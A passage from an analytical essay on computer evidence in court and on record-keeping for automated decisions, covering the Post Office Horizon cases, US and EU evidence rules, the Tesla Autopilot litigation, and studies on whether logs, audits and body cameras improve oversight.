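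The likely reason is that it was too easy to satisfy. A certificate from somebody responsible for the computer was normally enough. In 1993 the House of Lords even accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills in her shop had been working. A Post Office manager who sincerely believed Horizon was reliable could have signed a certificate for every trial. Moving the burden of proof to the keeper helps only if the keeper has to meet it with evidence such as error logs and test results.

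The Ministry of Justice raises a different objection in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. It blames the miscarriages on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. infolaw considers the emphasis on disclosure only partly right. In any case, the presumption and the failures to disclose reinforced each other. While the court presumed that Horizon worked, a request for its error logs looked like a fishing expedition, and without the logs nobody could rebut the presumption.

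### Why have the presumption at all?

Most computer evidence is accurate, and proving this every time would be slow. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents. The Ministry of Justice warns that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay cases, including rape prosecutions, which often rely on digital evidence.

Section 69 also encouraged objections that had nothing to do with accuracy. In one case that reached the House of Lords in 1997, a motorist had failed a breath test on a machine whose clock was more than an hour slow. A lower court had ruled out the result, although the clock played no part in measuring alcohol. The Lords restored the conviction. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, accepts that section 69 was a considerable imposition on the parties. But he thinks the courts then discarded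 its useful protections along with the imposition, causing serious injustice where one side had much less information or money than the other.

Marshall traces the Law Commission's mistake to the beliefs, summarised in Solicitors Journal, that the operator can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what the operator typed. Both beliefs are reasonable when a till prints gibberish. But Horizon's bugs produced a plausible figure for missing cash, and the obvious explanation was that the subpostmaster had taken the money or miscounted it. The welfare agency's wrong match is similarly hard to spot, since nothing about the entry looks odd until somebody checks the claimant's date of birth.

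This suggests presuming reliability for some kinds of output but not others. In its call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice raised the possibility of separating general digital evidence, such as text messages, from software-generated evidence. A person writes a text message, whereas Horizon calculated its shortfalls and the welfare system infers its matches. The distinction will not always be clear, since a phone also generates the time on a message, but it would keep most routine material out of disputes about reliability.

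### The unfinished English reform

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ran from January to April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as closed, with no outcome.

Members of the House of Lords tried twice in early 2026 to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. The first attempt, in February, would have brought back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, who sponsored the amendment, withdrew it in the hope that the government would offer something better. Her second amendment, in March, would have abolished the presumption but allowed a court to admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

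This answers most of the objection about delay, because nobody would have to prove that an undisputed text message was genuine. The second situation is more worrying, because a judge in 2010 might well have thought that nobody could reasonably challenge Horizon. Baroness Kidron asked the government how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. The amendment left that question to rules of court.

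Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, said he had gathered from a meeting with the minister that she intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work. He also read from a letter in which she described other countries' rules. France requires a party to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He added that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt, according to Parallel Parliament. That is a fair answer to the warning about delay, but the descriptions are too short to show whether the foreign requirements are any harder to satisfy than section 69 was.

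Little has visibly happened since the March debate. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, met ten days later, and its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. The chair expected a separate review of the criminal courts to occupy the committee for months. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not address computer evidence. In February, Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* had quoted another minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to reach a "logical conclusion".

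Arbuthnot pointed out that changing the criminal rules would also leave out civil cases. In 2007 the Post Office won about £26,000 in a civil case against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who represented himself, and the £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him. Disputes over welfare or credit would normally be outside the criminal courts too.

### How US courts admit machine records

In US federal courts, a party offering a record as evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. If a process or system generated the record, the party can describe that process or system and show that it produces an accurate result.

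Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a written certificate replace a live witness for two kinds of electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and a qualified person certifies how the system produces them. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certifier typically compares the copy's hash with the original's. A matching hash shows that the copy is faithful but doesn't show whether the software calculated correctly. In both cases, the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object.

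The standard for admitting a record into evidence is low, especially compared with the standard for human experts, though the opponent can still argue after admission that the record is wrong. Under Rule 702, an accountant's estimate of a company's losses must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) observes that a party offering an AI-generated estimate usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on reliability.

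Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap. It would have applied the Rule 702 standard to machine output offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. An advisory committee of judges and lawyers voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

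The draft attracted more than 70 written comments. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the rule could catch location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Others found the rule too narrow because it applied only when a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence, and so did not address deepfakes. Another concern was expense, since a party that cannot afford an expert on a complex AI system might lose useful evidence or be unable to answer its opponent's expert.

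On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. It also declined to publish a draft on deepfakes, which would have required a party to prove that a recording was genuine once its opponent had made an initial showing that AI had fabricated it. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the committee first wanted to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium. In June the body that oversees the committee sent Rule 707 back for revision and further study. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

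Rule 707 might not have applied to a case like Horizon anyway. A shortfall in a branch's accounts looks like ordinary bookkeeping, so a court could easily have decided that it involved no expert opinion. The welfare match is harder to classify, because comparing two dates of birth takes no expertise, but estimating the probability that two differently spelled names belong to one woman probably does.

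### When the record has gone

All of these rules work only if a record exists. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic information. It applies only if the party that lost the information should have preserved it for current or expected litigation, the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. The consequences depend on the harm and the party's intent. The table applies the rule to the welfare log, as if the claimant were suing the agency in a US federal court.

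| What happened | Likely consequence under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The agency deleted the log on its normal schedule, before it could expect a lawsuit | None |
| The agency forgot to stop deletion after she threatened to sue, but the supplier has a copy | None, because the copy replaces the log |
| The same, but there is no copy and her case suffers | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting her present evidence about the loss |
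| A manager deleted the log to keep it from her | The court may presume that it was unfavourable to the agency, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against the agency |
| The software never recorded which documents the caseworker opened | None, because nothing was lost |

Before 2015, some federal courts let a jury assume that evidence lost through negligence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. The current rule ended that by requiring proof of intent. Its drafters reasoned that someone who loses a file by accident may have lost evidence in their own favour, and that fear of severe penalties had led companies to spend too much on keeping everything. Both are good reasons, but intent is difficult to prove when the record keeper also holds the evidence of it, such as a manager's message to the IT department.

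The last row is the most worrying for the claimant, because an agency risks losing the case if it destroys a field that could count against it, but this rule does not penalize an agency that arranged never to collect the field.

### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Some missing records still exist, but nobody has found them. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, after the driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside that vehicle, and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

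The car's computer had assembled data about the collision, sent them to Tesla shortly after the impact and marked its own copy for deletion. When the plaintiffs asked for these data, Tesla said for years that it did not have them. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the deleted copy from the car's computer, along with signs that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of concealment. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything on purpose.

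On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had accepted some responsibility, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the dispute about the data affected the amount.

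The plaintiffs could contradict Tesla because the car had kept a second copy that was outside the company's control and that a skilled person could still read. A welfare claimant has no such copy, because the agency's system runs entirely on machines she cannot access. If the agency tells her that a log does not exist, she has to accept that or persuade a court to order a search.

### The EU's presumption against withholding

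The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) gives courts a response to a company that won't hand over evidence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The Directive eases this burden in stages:

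1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can take measures to protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

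A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or the link is at least likely, but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. This could help someone injured by a machine-learning system whose logs are complete but unreadable.

A manufacturer might try to avoid step 3 by keeping no evidence. The Directive partly addresses this by also presuming a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. Unlike Rule 37(e), the Directive can therefore apply when a record never existed, but only if there was a legal duty to log. For most high-risk AI systems, that duty comes from the AI Act and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, a year after the Directive starts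 to apply.

The Directive would not help the welfare claimant, whose only loss is money, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What a missing record should cost

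The rule about missing records matters before any dispute begins, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose the agency faces 100 disputes, each over €6,000, and that complete records would show it was wrong in 40 of them.

| Situation | What the agency pays |
|---|---|
| It keeps the records | 40 × €6,000 = €240,000 |
| The records are missing, and this counts in its favour | €0 |
| The records are missing, and this always counts against it | 100 × €6,000 = €600,000 |

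If missing records count in the agency's favour, it saves €240,000 plus the cost of storage by keeping none. A manager can do this without ordering any deletion, by choosing the cheaper software or rejecting a request for one more field in the log.

The opposite rule removes that temptation but penalizes an agency that loses records by accident. After a fire in its server room, the agency would pay €360,000 to people whose payments it had been right to stop, and anyone who heard about the fire would have a reason to complain. The agency would also have a strong incentive to keep copies of everyone's bank statements indefinitely, which would hurt the people the rule is meant to protect.

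Penalising only deliberate destruction, as Rule 37(e) does with its severest measures, seems the natural compromise. But its effect depends on how often someone can prove intent. If $p$ is that probability, and the agency loses all 100 disputes when caught and none otherwise, destroying the records pays whenever

$$600{,}000\,p < 240{,}000, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.4$$

If courts found intent in one case out of four, the dishonest agency would still be €90,000 better off on average. Real agencies also care about their reputation, and destroying evidence can be a crime, so the temptation is weaker than this figure implies. Still, a rule that depends on proving intent needs either a good chance of detection or an additional fine.

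A better approach would be to make the record's keeper explain the loss, since it knows its own systems. It would have to show when the record disappeared, who had access and what it did to recover a copy. If it could not, the tribunal would presume against it, but only on the question that the record would have answered. For example, if the list of documents a caseworker opened were missing, the tribunal could presume that the caseworker never looked at the bank statement, but not that the claimant had no wages.

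Even if the explanation is convincing, somebody must still bear the burden of proof. It seems fair to divide it by who could have known what. The agency would have to prove what happened inside its system, and the claimant would give evidence about her own life, such as where she was working that month. The same division could cover fields the agency never recorded, if the law or its own rules required them. Without that condition, the agency would be liable for failing to predict every question someone might ask. The presumption should also lapse once the agency has lawfully deleted a record at the end of its retention period, unless a dispute had already begun.

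Even this would leave hard cases when a dispute surfaces decades later. Two convictions linked to Capture had reached the Court of Appeal by June 2026. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that the Post Office opposes the appeals, partly on the grounds that it is unclear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence against the defendants. The board that advises on Horizon compensation calls this opposition a blatant conflict of interest. Lord Beamish says in Parallel Parliament that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office said it had no information about Capture, and campaigners had to piece together how the program worked. One of the defendants has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the court's decision.

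## Whether keeping records improves oversight

The people prosecuted over Capture suffered because records were missing, but it doesn't follow that an organisation with good records makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them. A record of a wrong decision leads to a correction only if four things happen:

1. Someone reads it.
2. The reader understands it well enough to notice the mistake.
3. The reader has the authority to correct the decision, or can reach someone who has.
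4. That person does correct it.

The losses compound quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the welfare agency reads 5 per cent of its files, and its readers notice 60 per cent of the mistakes in them. They have the power to correct 80 per cent of the mistakes they notice, and they use that power 80 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 wrong decisions, the agency would correct about 19. A log so clear that readers noticed every mistake would raise this to 32, and reading twice as many files instead would raise it to 38. Better logs alone may therefore achieve little. An appeal improves one person's odds, because a tribunal will open her file, but many people never appeal.

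### What police body cameras changed

If people behave better when they know a record exists, the record could help even if nobody reads it. The best evidence on this comes from police body cameras. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) tested the idea on 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. They grouped similar officers within each police district or special unit, then randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and none to the other 1,035. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with about 14 for the others, so most officers kept to their assigned group.

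The cameras had no detectable effect on uses of force or complaints from the public. The estimated effect was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers (standard error 87), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers (standard error 41), which is also compatible with no effect.

Yokum and colleagues considered several ways their study could have missed a real effect. The cameras may have influenced both groups, since officers with and without them attended about a third of calls together, but neither group's conduct changed noticeably after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have made officers careful, but the cameras had no effect at night either, when fewer bystanders are filming. The figures on force came from the officers' own reports. The researchers think it implausible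 that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while barely affecting reported force, though they cannot rule it out from their data.

Later reviews are slightly more favourable. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies and found that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6 per cent. They could not tell whether officers treated people better or people had become less willing to complain. They estimated that use of force fell by 6.8 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 19.5 per cent fall to a 7.9 per cent rise. Cameras may reduce force more in departments that give officers little choice about when to record.

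Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, combined 18 US studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Use of force was 11 per cent lower with the reforms and complaints were 18 per cent lower, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures also cover other reforms, such as training. They also found that researchers rarely check how well a department carried out its reform, so a study may report that cameras had no effect without establishing whether any supervisor watched the footage.

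For automated decisions, these results are mainly relevant to how staff behave. A caseworker who knows that the log lists the documents she opens might check more carefully, or she might open each one for a second and close it. The police results are a reason not to expect much from logging alone. They are weaker evidence on whether records help to correct mistakes, because hardly any of this research examined whether footage settled disputes correctly. The Washington trial found no effect on prosecutions, but its data covered only the original charges. Lum and colleagues state that existing studies don't show whether cameras strengthen police accountability.

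### Finding the mistakes

Police, prosecutors, journalists and everyone else together review 5 per cent or less of police footage, according to estimates cited in *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025). In 2020 the Phoenix police uploaded more than 483,000 hours of video. Watching all of it within a year would take about 270 employees if each watched 1,800 hours.

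An agency can check a random sample of its decisions instead. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong and the checker examines $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who recognises every mistake on sight has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 500, and about a 95 per cent chance in a sample of 3,000. The table shows the chances when the checker misses some mistakes.

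| Files checked | Checker recognises every mistake | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

A checker who recognises only half the mistakes has to read twice as many files to have the same chance of finding one. If the log omits the claimant's date of birth, the checker may not recognise any wrong matches, however many files they read.

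If an agency makes a million decisions a year and one in 1,000 is wrong, roughly 1,000 people will receive a wrong decision. Checking a random sample of 3,000 files would find about three of them and, at 20 minutes a file, would take 1,000 hours. Random checks can therefore reveal that a system has a fault, but somebody must then trace the cause and search for everyone else it affected. Even a perfect checker who finds no mistakes in 3,000 files can't rule out an error rate of about one in 1,000, so a clean sample is only limited reassurance.

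Targeted checks are more efficient if the agency knows where to look. In the earlier example, the software wrongly matched 3 per cent of claimants with transliterated names and 0.5 per cent of the others. A perfect checker who examined 100 claimants with transliterated names would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong match. The chance would be about 53 per cent if the 100 were drawn from all claimants, and 39 per cent if they were drawn only from those without transliterated names. But an agency that looked only where it expected trouble would miss any fault it had not thought of and could not estimate its overall error rate, so it should reserve some of its checks for a random sample.

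### Software that reads the records

AI can read every record, which no team of supervisors could do. Watts and colleagues studied two Arizona police departments that used Truleo to transcribe body-camera audio and label each encounter. The software rates an encounter "highly professional" if the officer says at least 25 words before taking official action, uses no impolite language, and neither uses nor threatens force. It can label conduct substandard only after a supervisor confirms the problem. The criteria for "highly professional" are easy to apply to a whole department, but an officer could meet them while carrying out an unlawful search.

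The study compared the views of 84 officers in two departments. Officers in one department had received automatic emails of praise, and they found the software more appropriate for their work than officers in the other department did. This result may help a police chief introduce such a tool, but it does not show that the tool finds misconduct.

Even an accurate program that reads logs produces many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Aegis, the tool that checks AI agents' actions before they happen, blocked all 48 attacks in a test that Nian and colleagues describe, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. Suppose a program that reads welfare files has the same rate of false alarms and catches 90 per cent of wrong decisions. Out of a million decisions, 1,000 of them wrong, it would flag 900 mistakes and nearly 12,000 correct decisions. A human checker would open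 about 14 flagged files to find one mistake, compared with about 1,000 files chosen at random. But with about 13 false alarms for every mistake, the checker may stop reading the flagged files closely.

The program could also repeat the system's mistakes if it relies on the same employer's file. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker can miss the same things as the system it checks if both use the same model and evidence. Only four of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described an independent checker. AI readers can also misread, as some did in the Hugging Face inquiry, so people need to check a sample of the files the program passes as well as those it flags.

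### Recognising a mistake

People can misjudge an accurate recording because of what it leaves out of view. A dashboard camera can show an officer's body, but a camera on the officer's chest mostly shows other people. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* describes experiments in which viewers saw the same incidents from one position or the other. Those who watched body-camera footage thought the officer had acted less intentionally, partly because they saw less of him.

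Recorded interrogations have a similar problem. Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, showed people a staged confession filmed from different positions. Viewers thought the police had used least coercion when the camera showed only the suspect, and most when it showed only the detective. A complete recording may therefore favour the police because of where they put the camera.

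Commentary can have a similar effect. *Carry-over effects of priming viewers with pro and anti-establishment messages in video content* describes an experiment in which 239 people watched a murder suspect's filmed re-enactment. They rated their belief in his guilt from 1 to 7 before and after. Among those who heard the prosecution's narration, the average rose from 3.55 to 4.61. Without narration it rose from 3.19 to 3.70, and with the defence's narration it did not change significantly. The participants already knew this famous case well, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

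Nobody has shown that logs mislead readers in the same way, but the risk is plausible. A log that names only the caseworker may work like a camera that shows only one person. If the agency calls the match "confirmed" in a summary, that could influence the tribunal as the prosecution's narration influenced viewers. The tribunal would be sensible to read the log entries before either side's account of them.

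Experiments with people who review software's recommendations are closer to the caseworker's situation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their experience. A caseworker who sees "undeclared income: likely" before she opens the file may be influenced just as easily.

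Explanations do not reliably solve this. In another experiment, 220 clinicians read short descriptions of imaginary patients and chose antidepressants for them, some with recommendations from software. Their choices became significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The experiment does not measure how often real patients would suffer. Still, an explanation that staff like could make them worse at rejecting bad proposals, so an agency should test whether its explanations help caseworkers do this.

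### The power and the will to correct it

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Where changes were forbidden, a log of advisers' approvals would have looked like evidence of human review even though advisers could not disagree with the software.

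In other cases, the people who examined a system had no power over it. When the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Staff with both knowledge and authority may still put their employer's interests first. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without this feature, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Australia's Robodebt scheme had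 the same problem. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare claimants' declared income with tax data, and staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices. Many staff processed the notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

These findings apply directly to the welfare agency, although they come from different kinds of evidence. The experiment can separate the effect of a recommendation from other influences, while the Polish and Australian cases show conditions that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They suggest that the agency should measure how many corrections reviewers propose, how many of those corrections managers reject, and how long claimants wait for their money after a reviewer finds a mistake. More logging would not solve the problem if reviewers reported 200 wrong matches and the agency corrected only 12.

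### Is prevention better than a later audit?

The claimant would rather the agency had asked for her payslips before stopping her payment than win her appeal six months later. On this view, money spent on records would do more good if it were spent on preventing wrong decisions.

Nian and colleagues reply that records and checks made before an action are not alternatives. Someone may need to know why software blocked an action, or what happened after it allowed one. The checks also produce evidence. Aegis, for example, records its decision on each action. If the welfare system did not allow a payment to be stopped until a caseworker had opened the bank statement, it could record the opening at the same time.

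This is a good argument that an agency can use both prevention and records, but it doesn't show that the evidence will lead to better decisions. A preventive check also enforces only the rules somebody thought to write. The caseworker could open the bank statement as required and still not notice that the employer's file described another woman.

The objection remains convincing for actions that nobody can undo. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. An agency can pay a claimant the money it owes her, but by then she may have lost her flat.

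### Whom the logs serve

Developers usually design logs to find faults in their own software. A log of an AI agent's actions may show that the agent sent a message, which helps a developer reproduce an error. Shi and DiFranzo observe that the log may not show who authorised the agent to write to that recipient, which policy allowed the message, or who can retract it. Only six of their 63 documents clearly described a point at which someone could stop an action before it took effect, and only two clearly described how to undo or repair one. Only one clearly described how to contest an action, and it was general work on contestable AI, not a description of a working agent.

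They warn that such logs can replace accountability. The company can see everything its agent did, while the person harmed has to prove the mistake without access to the log. They propose giving each action an identifier and providing different views of the same record. A developer would see the technical errors, an auditor would see the permissions and policies, and the affected person would see the action that concerned her and how to challenge it.

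This would help the claimant, because her letter could include a number that leads directly to the match. Printing the number would cost the agency little, but someone would have to respond when she quoted it. The evidence for the objection is also limited, because one person classified most of the documents and nobody has measured whether a second person would have agreed. However, the burden on the affected person doesn't depend on those counts, and separate views will not remove it unless the agency has a duty to respond.

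### Records as a formality

Organisations can also keep records and commission audits mainly to look responsible. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing" and gives examples from before the current wave of AI rules. After a company commits privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires it to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against several of its services during the same period. Such an assessment checks whether a company meets its own goals, so a company with modest goals can pass easily.

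Even a critical audit may change little. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a review of its effects on civil rights. In the 89-page final report, published in July 2020, the auditors described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". They had read and understood the evidence, but they had no authority to make the company act. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them.

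The German Marshall Fund proposes settling who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it takes place and which standards apply. Clear standards would make weak audits easier to spot and let outsiders compare companies, but they would not have forced Facebook to change its policies. Somebody needs the power to impose a deadline or a penalty to do that. This part of the objection remains until a law or a contract provides that power.

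### The cost of being watched

A detailed log of welfare decisions exposes details of claimants' lives and gives caseworkers reason to fear that managers will use it to rank them. Police officers have had similar worries about AI that reviews their footage. Watts and colleagues report that police unions in Seattle and in Vallejo, California, pushed to stop its use, and that officers in another study disliked feedback from AI much more than feedback through a supervisor. Officers may sometimes be trying to avoid legitimate scrutiny, but staff who distrust a system can find ways around it, which makes the record worse.

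Nian and colleagues argue that cost and privacy are reasons to design records better rather than abandon them, but how to do this without losing evidence is still an open question. Shi and DiFranzo are more cautious about logging itself, and warn that collecting more information than a dispute requires can increase surveillance without helping anyone obtain a correction. Only nine of the documents they examined clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance.

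This objection is difficult to dismiss because caseworkers and claimants lose some privacy as soon as the software records them, but they benefit only if someone later reads the record and acts on it. Before adding a field to the record, the agency should be able to name who will use it and which mistake it would help them correct. The agency should also bar managers from using these records to judge individual performance, except where there is evidence of misconduct.

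Shi and DiFranzo suggest that organisations keep detailed evidence for a limited time and preserve it selectively once a dispute begins. This would suit a claimant who receives a letter and objects within weeks, but it would not protect someone who was not told that a system had moved her down a housing waiting list. The agency might delete the evidence before she knew there was anything to dispute.
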